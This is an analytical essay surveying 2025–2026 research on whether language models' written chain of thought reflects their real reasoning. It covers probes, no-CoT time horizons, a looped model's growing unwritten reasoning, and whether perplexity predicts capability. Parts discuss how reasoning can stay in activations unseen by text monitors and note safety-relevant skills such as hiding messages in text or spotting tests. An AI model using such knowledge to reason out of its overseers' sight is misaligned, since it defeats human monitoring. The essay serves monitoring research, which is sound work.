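In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of finding out when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B had settled on an answer. They cut the reasoning off and forced the model to answer. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the network's activations (the internal values it computes for each token). Finally, they had another language model read the reasoning so far and report whether the text had indicated an answer.

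On MMLU questions, forced answers and the probe usually matched the final answer from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could identify it. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

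On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To compare the benchmarks, the researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of that model's text lagged behind its activations.

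The experiment shows that the text didn't reveal how settled the answer was. The word "performative" goes beyond this evidence because it suggests pretense. Changes of approach and phrases such as "wait" were about twice as common in chains where the probe was less confident, so the expressions of doubt weren't merely for show.

Even when reasoning helps, much of it can come after the model has settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) examined only chains of reasoning that had greatly raised a model's confidence, and excluded those where the model could already answer correctly. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% of the way through for GPT-OSS-20B.

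To test the text after the jump, researchers altered 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when the changes came after the jump, but in only 61% when they came before it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the tests with later changes left the original solution in place, while those with earlier changes removed everything after the jump. The later text often rechecks the answer, and these results don't show that checking is useless, because a check that found an error would probably have moved the jump to a later sentence.

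Reading an answer from a model's activations can also mislead, because just before the model writes a name, its activations have to contain information about that name, whether or not it will be the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidates and examined the moment before it first mentioned a wrong one. A probe for the upcoming name was right 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, against 19% by chance.

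This doesn't overturn the findings on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested a different Qwen model on MMLU, using a probe that had access to all the preceding reasoning, and found the final answer easier to read than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues also got much the same results from forced answers as from their probe.

Stronger evidence of early decisions comes from changing the activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a reasoning model's activations whether it would use a tool, such as a search engine, sometimes before it had written any tokens. Pushing the activations toward the opposite choice reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

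### The chance of finishing correctly

A forced answer shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning, whereas *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's chance of reaching the correct answer if it continues. The researchers had the model complete the same partial chain of thought 128 times, and they call the share of completions that reached the correct answer the potential.

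Before the model writes anything on the baker's problem, the potential is its chance of solving the problem in writing, about 0.92. After it has written 84, the potential is 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.96. The potential barely changes, while the probability of 65 as a forced answer rises from 0.12 to 0.90. The multiplication is easy for the model, but it still has to write the result down. Bachmann and colleagues point out that in long multiplications, too, a step that doesn't raise the potential may still be necessary.

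They mainly studied problems from the AIME mathematics competition that the models solved only some of the time. Depending on the model, the potential rose more or less steadily in only 15% to 45% of the chains that ended correctly. It often jumped when the model found a key idea and fell when the model tried an approach that didn't work. Sometimes it jumped at a trivial calculation that the model tended to get wrong, so a person reading the solution could easily misjudge which step had been hard for the model.

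In 20% of correct chains from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the potential stayed low until very near the end. The researchers attribute nearly all such cases to guessing. In one example from another small model, the reasoning looked relevant, but the answer, 80, didn't follow from it. A grader who checked only the answer would have counted this as successful reasoning.

Other results suggest the text often contains real progress toward the answer. A small Qwen3 model solved problems it had previously failed when it was given the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning. This worked even with text from GPT-OSS-20B, a model from a different developer with a different reasoning style. The small model had no access to the stronger model's activations, so the help must have come from the text.

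### When the model has to write

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) offer the main argument for trusting written reasoning despite the failures in hint tests. They want to monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning for signs of planned misbehavior. They say a model might write down such plans either because it tends to think out loud or because it can't complete the task without writing out its reasoning.

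The argument for necessity is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. If the model can't solve a problem without writing, the text must therefore carry part of the computation. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn from human language and tend to use words in their usual senses.

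The first part of the argument is much more secure than the second because it follows from the architecture, whereas the second, that the reasoning is readable, depends on training. The rewording test by Lanham and colleagues supports the second part for a model from 2023, but Korbak and colleagues warn that more reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary language. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable could also make the text less informative.

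Written reasoning can be incomplete even when it is readable and the model needs it to reach its answer. A model might have to write out a long calculation but not mention that a hint gave the result to aim for. Korbak and colleagues accept that incriminating reasoning could stay in the activations while the text looks harmless, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Fewer problems also require written reasoning as models learn to do more internally.

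METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) takes a similar position, asking whether the written reasoning is informative enough for practical monitoring, not whether it is complete. METR recommends treating the reasoning more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as the model's story about itself. This fits the evidence better than treating the whole text as either a transcript or a fabrication.

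### Easy problems and bare probabilities

The necessity argument gives no assurance on problems that a model can solve without writing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a distilled 14-billion-parameter model that had to find the fastest of five runners. A reading of its inner layers gave the final answer a probability of 0.97 from the first step. The model then wrote ten more steps, working out the average speeds correctly. A reader can confirm that these calculations support the answer, but not that the model performed them before settling on it, because it might have compared the speeds more roughly.

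The probability of 0.97 doesn't show how the model reached its answer either, because it measures an output and contains no steps. In the baker's problem, the direct answer 84 had a probability of 0.24. The network may have done the multiplication but not the subtraction, or it may have learned that the answer to such stories is often the product of the first two numbers. Networks that work in different ways could assign the same probabilities.

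Plotting the answer's probability at each step of the written reasoning shows when the answer becomes likely, but can fail to identify the important step. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* includes a case where the probability rose only when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, not at the earlier step that contained the inference.

Researchers therefore have to look inside the network, and even addition has proved difficult to trace there. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines how a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 handles the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when digits add up to ten or more. Probes could read the carries from the network's activations. Dalton then swapped activations between 64 pairs of problems with opposite carries. If the network used the carry as people do, each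 swap should have changed exactly one digit of its answer. One swapping method produced the expected answer in at most 12.5% of cases, and another never did. The network may spread the carry over many places, Dalton may have altered the wrong ones, or the network may not add column by column at all, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

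## How much can current models work out before writing anything?

The argument that a model has to write down its reasoning applies only to problems too hard for one forward pass. In 2022 these included most multi-step school arithmetic problems, since text-davinci-002 got fewer than one in five MultiArith problems right when it answered directly. Models can now solve much harder problems this way, and researchers measure the limit by how many minutes a problem takes a human.

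### A scale in human minutes

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it gets right half the time with no written reasoning. The method comes from METR's work on agents, which can write as much as they like, and needs only one change:

1. Collect questions and find out how long people need for each.
2. Have the model answer them, and prevent it from writing any reasoning first.
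3. Fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time along the bottom.
4. Find the time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. If t is the human time for a question and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where k is the slope. Each time t doubles, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fall by k. For a horizon of 3 minutes and a slope of 1, the formula gives these chances:

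| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | −2 | 88% |
| 1.5 minutes | −1 | 73% |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 6 minutes | +1 | 27% |
| 12 minutes | +2 | 12% |

A model with a 3-minute horizon therefore still fails about one in eight questions that take a person 45 seconds, and correctly answers about one in eight that take a person 12 minutes. These times measure how hard a question is for people, and the model may answer almost immediately.

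### Claude Opus 4.5 on competition problems

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy problems from mathematics competitions. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt included ten example problems with answers but no working. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", so these were forced answers. Other companies' models didn't allow this, so Greenblatt put the word at the end of their prompts instead.

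Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right this way. When the prompt contained each problem five times instead of once, it got 51%. Its time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, meaning it was right about half the time on problems that would take a strong high-school student that long.

One problem in that range is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing any reasoning. It failed on another problem in that range, which was to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. When it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, it solved 90.6% of the whole set, about twice as many problems as it solved without written reasoning.

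Repeating the problem is an odd trick, since the second copy contains no new information. Weaker models gained less from it:

| Model | Problem given once (%) | Problem given five times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Greenblatt estimates that, once a model is good enough to benefit, repeating the problem lengthens its horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3. Filler tokens helped Opus 4.5 by about the same amount, so the benefit may come from having more positions to compute in rather than from rereading the problem. Either way, a model's horizon depends on elicitation even when it writes no reasoning.

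### Forty-three benchmarks

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and colleagues extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Their 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, software tool use and some skills that matter for safety, such as hiding messages in ordinary text. They used a separate prompt for each benchmark and restricted the output format to stop the models from reasoning in writing.

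They measured the difficulty of each question by the average time a person would need to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper, and by the number of tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, needed. They ran o3-mini eight times on each question and counted the tokens in the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer.

| | Human time | o3-mini's reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
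| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Trend extended to 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Trend extended to 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The token scale is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of human speed, but it has weaknesses. The researchers dropped every question that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts, and a question that takes o3-mini many tokens may be easy for a network that has learned a shortcut. The interval is also narrower partly because the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human times but not in the token counts.

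Growth on both scales is slower than METR found for software agents that reason in writing, whose horizon doubled every 182 days. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. This explanation is consistent with the theoretical limit on how many sequential steps a model can perform in a single pass.

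Three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. Ward and colleagues think it is probably too short to make complicated long-term plans. They also stress that they measured how much reasoning a model could do without writing, not how much it actually hides, since some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

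### The jump to GPT-6 Astra

Within half a year, the forecast looked much too cautious, at least for mathematics. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which included a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without writing any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test had reached an estimated 6 minutes at most, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

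Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings, which would have taken nearly three years at one doubling every 373 days. Ward and colleagues' trend reaches 25 minutes only in 2030 and would need about eight more months to reach 40.

The two studies used different questions and different people as the standard, so the 40 minutes is not directly comparable to the 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The institute's figure is for competition mathematics alone, and a strong competition student works faster than a typical person. The comparison between 40 and 6 minutes is much more reliable because both figures come from the same kind of test. Even at the rate of the fastest-growing subject in the earlier study, which doubled every 246 days, an increase from 6 to 40 minutes would have taken about 22 months.

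Rohan Subramani at first suspected that Astra had memorized the answers to the problems in such tests. To check, Subramani wrote new questions that require a model to look up one fact to find the next, and gave 24 prompts to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts told the models to give the answer in their first token. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 replies from each model, and the replies contained no written reasoning.

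One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave a certain airport its name, and the questions differ in how they identify the airport:

| How the question identifies the airport | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| It serves the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
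| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Each row adds another fact for the model to find. The two middle rows had 50 attempts each, so the difference between them could easily be chance, but the fall from 100% to 20% is far too large for that. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five linked facts when some are obscure, and Sol's at two or three.

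The results are good evidence that Astra can do more unwritten reasoning than Sol, because neither model could have seen these questions before. They don't rule out that memory contributed to the 40-minute figure, which comes from a different kind of problem. They also show that a long horizon in one subject doesn't guarantee a long one in another. Astra often gets some of these questions wrong, even though Subramani estimates that people who know the facts could answer them in under two minutes.

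### Better prediction

OpenAI's researchers have studied what makes models better at reasoning without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. Models were better at reasoning without writing if their base models had lower perplexity, which means the base models predicted held-out text better. Some changes in architecture also helped.

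A plausible explanation for the first result is that people often state a conclusion without showing how they reached it, so a network can predict such text better if it does some of the missing work internally. A model could therefore become better at unwritten reasoning without anyone training it to hide its reasoning or even to give short answers. But lower perplexity usually comes with a bigger network and more training data, and we can't tell from a correlation across models which of these matters most.

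draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same relationship and found a strong correlation. The post also argues that architecture can add to the effect, with Astra as the main example. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, explains that Astra appears to be on trend in OpenAI's analysis because OpenAI included it when fitting the line. When the post's analysis left Astra out, the model scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. A machine-written summary is a weak source for an exact figure, but the point about the fit is sound, since an unusual model can pull a trend line towards itself.

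### Running the same layers twice

Looping is the change in architecture that has attracted the most attention. A looped transformer sends the output of its layers back through the same layers before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses its 22 layers twice and so has the depth of a 44-layer network without extra weights. The experimental model Huginn-0125 also loops its layers.

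Looping clearly increases the number of sequential steps in a pass, and so the opaque serial depth, but how much this contributed to Astra's results is less clear. The news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer and, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning readable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in a statement included in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) that the depth of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

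If depth is what matters, this should be fairly reassuring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* supports the view that a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Raschka also doubts that looping is the cause of Astra's shorter written reasoning. In a long article that 机器之心 translated as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, Raschka offers the simpler explanation that stronger models make fewer mistakes and so write less to correct them. That may well explain why Astra writes less when it is free to write, but not how it solves hard problems when it writes nothing.

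Subramani suggests that looping may help more than the factor of two implies. Suppose a network stores facts about rivers in its lower layers but works out that Einstein was born in Ulm only in a higher one. An ordinary transformer cannot then look up the city's river in the same pass, but a looped one can, because its lower layers run again with "Ulm" available. A looped network can also carry far more information from one round to the next than fits into a single written token.

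This would explain Astra's success with chains of facts, but it is still a hypothesis. The best test would be to train two networks on the same data with the same total depth, one looped and one not, and compare their forced answers. Comparing Astra with Sol can't settle the question because they differ in too many other ways.

### How far to trust the minutes

Memorized answers can make a horizon look much longer than it is. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80% to 90% of the problems in some well-known competition sets without reasoning, and that its accuracy didn't depend on their difficulty. A model working out the answers should have done worse on the harder problems. Greenblatt therefore excluded those sets and used more obscure problems, on which accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. That makes widespread memorization unlikely, though some of the problems and their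 answers had probably appeared in training data.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include questions that only require recalling a fact. A model can know an obscure fact that a person would need minutes to find, so their 3-minute figure reflects recall as well as reasoning.

The human times are another weak point. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long each problem would take a typical person who qualifies for the AIME competition. The larger study used measured times for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest.

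If a model overestimates all the human times by the same factor, the horizon will be too high by that factor, but the doubling time won't change, because the error cancels when one horizon is divided by another. Errors that grow with the length of the task don't cancel, and long tasks are probably the hardest to estimate. When Ward and colleagues used only the questions with measured times, the best human times in the data, the doubling time was 349 days. That is close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from 166 to 1,883 days, or from about half a year to about five years.

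Other problems make the horizons too short. Reasoning models have learned to write at length before they answer, so they have had little practice with prompts that demand an immediate answer. Better prompts could raise their scores, as repeating the problem did for Opus 4.5. Ward and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on what models can do without visible reasoning.

Some models also reason in writing despite the instructions. According to Barlark, the analysis of perplexity excluded any Claude model that did so on more than 10% of questions, and counted such replies from the remaining Claude models as wrong. Counting them as wrong is cautious because it can only lower a model's score.

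A horizon is a lower bound only if the evaluator has accounted for memorized answers and unrequested reasoning, and if the human times aren't overestimated. Greenblatt's figure for Opus 4.5 meets the first two conditions fairly well, since the problems were obscure and the model was forced to answer immediately. With the newest models, outsiders often have to rely on the developer's count of reasoning tokens to check for unrequested reasoning.

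### More than recall

Current models can do some reasoning before they write anything, so direct answers can test reasoning as well as memory. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 46% of nested arithmetic problems right without writing, and about 60% when the prompt contained each problem ten times. It could hardly have memorized the answers, because software had generated the problems for the experiment. Astra's answers to Subramani's new questions also required it to combine facts, even if it had learned each fact in training.

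Direct answers still leave out much of what a model can do. Opus 4.5 solved twice as many competition problems when it could write out its reasoning, and Astra often failed on chains of facts that a person could follow in two minutes. A direct answer tests both recall and the reasoning a model can do in a forward pass, and models differ greatly in how much they can do. The same direct-answer benchmark may therefore test mostly memory in one model and substantial reasoning in another. To separate the two, an evaluator needs newly written questions that use familiar facts.

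## Do probabilities predict what a model can do once it reasons in writing?

Testing a model with written reasoning can take a lot of compute, because the model may write thousands of tokens for each question. Measuring answer probabilities takes less, and developers can do it throughout training, long before the model can write out a solution. If these probabilities predicted how well the finished model would reason in writing, they would be useful even though they measure something else. The usual argument for relying on them is that they change smoothly as models improve, whereas scores on graded answers can jump.

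### Smooth probabilities and sudden success

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Log-probability per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.1% |
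| 0.65 | −0.43 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | −0.22 | 11% |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 90% |

The improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 hardly affects the graded score. The next improvement, from 0.80 to 0.95, is half as large but raises the score by 49 points. Someone who saw only the grades might think the model had suddenly acquired the ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to explain abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in large models. They gave models from the GPT-3 family problems such as multiplying two two-digit numbers. When they required an exact match, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose sharply. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved gradually with size. They also reviewed BIG-Bench, the larger collection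 from which BIG-Bench Hard comes, and found that two metrics, exact match and a grade for choosing the right option, accounted for more than 92% of the reported sudden abilities.

"Mirage" describes the suddenness of the jump better than the gain in ability. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the difference between 11% and 60% is real for anyone who needs the program. The paper's more useful lesson is that a developer who had tracked the probabilities might have predicted the jump.

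Written reasoning can amplify small improvements in the same way. A solution with 50 steps, each right 98% of the time, has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. At 99% per step, the chance is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. This may partly explain why zero-shot CoT did so little for the small models that Kojima and colleagues tested. But this calculation is a poor way to forecast what current models will do, because they can notice and correct mistakes and can reach the same answer by many routes. The probability of one particular solution may therefore be a poor guide to their chance of success.

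### The wrong options change too

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict for a different reason. On all three questions in the invented example below, a larger model gives the correct option four times the probability that a smaller one does.

| Question | Correct option, small → large model | Strongest wrong option, small → large model | Result, small → large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.05 | wrong → right |
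| 2 | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.10 | right → wrong |
| 3 | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.12 | wrong → wrong |

Accuracy is one in three for both models. To predict accuracy, a developer would also have to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

Schaeffer and others studied this problem in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. In a summary of the work, Schaeffer says that the log-probability of the correct answer closely follows training computation. The relationship weakens when researchers convert log-probabilities into probabilities, weakens again when they compare the correct option only with the listed wrong ones, and is weakest for accuracy.

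Wrong options need not become steadily less likely as models improve, because a better model also learns which mistakes people tend to make. On Hu and Frank's trick questions, for example, larger models assigned much higher probability to the intuitive wrong answers than to the correct ones.

Developers of base models therefore often track the probability of the correct answer directly. They can fit a curve to this probability across several small models, extend the curve to a larger model, and use a second curve to convert the predicted probability into accuracy. Comparisons by Qian and colleagues (2026) support this measure, especially for small models.

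All of this concerns direct answers. A developer who can predict how often a model will choose the right option still can't assume that the model will do well when it reasons in writing.

### One number for a whole model

Perplexity doesn't depend on any benchmark's options. Developers usually report its logarithm, log-perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss when they measure it on a base model. For a text of n tokens,

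log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability of "chocolate", then does the same for the other tokens. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.80, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, the same as if the model were always choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

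In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program needs fewer bits to store text that it can predict well. Pachocki also wants developers to base shared safety limits partly on perplexity, agreeing not to train past a given level until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

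OpenAI published measurements for its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for one internal model. The base models behind GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a log-perplexity of about 0.90, and GPT-4.5 has about 0.876. GPT-4.5's lower value raises the typical probability of the right token from about 40.5% to 41.6%. Because this difference applies to every token, it makes a passage of 100 tokens about 16 times more likely.

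*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects a similar burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms for training AI, perhaps as early as 2027. But nobody has a table that converts perplexity into abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a blog post that broadly welcomes the data, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Researchers can match abilities to perplexity values afterwards, but that is much easier than predicting the abilities in advance.

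Comparing models from different developers is also difficult. Developers split text into tokens differently, which affects the averages, but dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves that problem. A harder problem is that a model predicts the test text better if its training data resembled it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025 to find out whether better data or better model designs had contributed more. Because the training data differed, they couldn't fairly compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs 3.7 times, though the benchmark scores were noisier than loss would have been.

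### The break in early 2026

Log-perplexity in OpenAI's data has recently fallen much faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the measurements. In the fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

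The steep line isn't a direct measure of progress, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models are now becoming more capable seven times faster than before. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years even though the line was nearly flat, mostly through later training and the move to written reasoning.

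The data also don't show why the fall became faster. Cotra and colleagues plotted the models by release date, so a company that releases several delayed improvements close together will seem to speed up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should be the default explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, and gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that it already had. This explanation fits the timing well. If gw is right, the models really did get better at prediction, but the new rate may not last once OpenAI has finished catching up.

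The measurements themselves are open to some doubt. They come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company acknowledges is a small set. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and has pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which would help them predict code in particular. The data cover only 13 models, so the steep part of the curve must depend on a few of them.

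### Same loss, different scores

The main objection to using perplexity as a measure of capability is that it measures only the base model. A developer can later train the model to reason at length, which changes what it can do without changing the base model's perplexity.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this objection in December while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

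| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first by perplexity, but o3 and o1 have higher capability scores. A limit based only on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3. The mismatch is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their capability scores are 130, 133 and 140.

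Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. This seems right if it means that a developer can expect at least a certain level of ability from a good base model after ordinary further training. It would be wrong for a base model without that training, since a model can predict text very well and still fail a test by not answering the question.

Anthropic also worries about how developers would respond to a limit. They might train smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Or, as Lorica notes, they could use the delay to find better ways to train. Kaplan still supports sharing loss data, but wants developers to combine it with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

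### How much changes at fixed perplexity?

OpenAI's models show that perplexity can miss a large gain, but four models are too few to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%…*, made an estimate from 19 open-weight reasoning models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted

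capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

The number c is the yearly gain in the capability score among models with the same perplexity. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, and 6.9 divided by 13.3 is 0.52. Capability at fixed perplexity therefore rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. (The title is easy to misread as saying that the models themselves improved by 52%.)

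The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It uses the release date as well as perplexity, so perplexity alone may not predict capability this accurately.

Ivanov used web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all newer than the models' training data. The kind of text made little difference to the result, which partly answers Ord's worry about code. The worry may still apply to OpenAI's data, because OpenAI used a different text and the training mix of its models may have changed in a different way.

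If the estimate also holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for them, and notes that under a cap, developers could improve only later training and the amount of computation per answer. They would probably put more effort into both, so progress could be faster than the past trend suggests. They might also find ways to make their models' perplexity look worse than it should. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could have any level of capability.

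The estimate probably understates how much difference written reasoning makes. All 19 models already reason in writing, so it measures the improvement from one reasoning model to the next and leaves out the original move to reasoning. In OpenAI's figures, which include that move, the score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, released less than a year apart. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, the same rise would have taken more than three years. This comparison is rough because the two analyses use different versions of the index.

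Neither analysis separates the effect of written reasoning from the other effects of later training. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at using tools or at the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. Researchers could separate these effects by making the same models answer without writing out their reasoning first. If o3's lead over GPT-4o mostly disappeared, most of it would have come from the written reasoning.

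### When perplexity can replace a test

A probability measure can replace a test with written reasoning only while the relationship between the two stays the same. This is most likely within one series of models, when a developer uses similar data and gives every base model the same later training. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool in this setting and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A developer can use loss to choose between two base models without first training both to reason.

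The relationship is much less reliable when the later training changes, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Perplexity may be a better guide to what models can do without written reasoning, since draganover found a strong correlation there, but that doesn't show that it predicts how much they gain from reasoning in writing.

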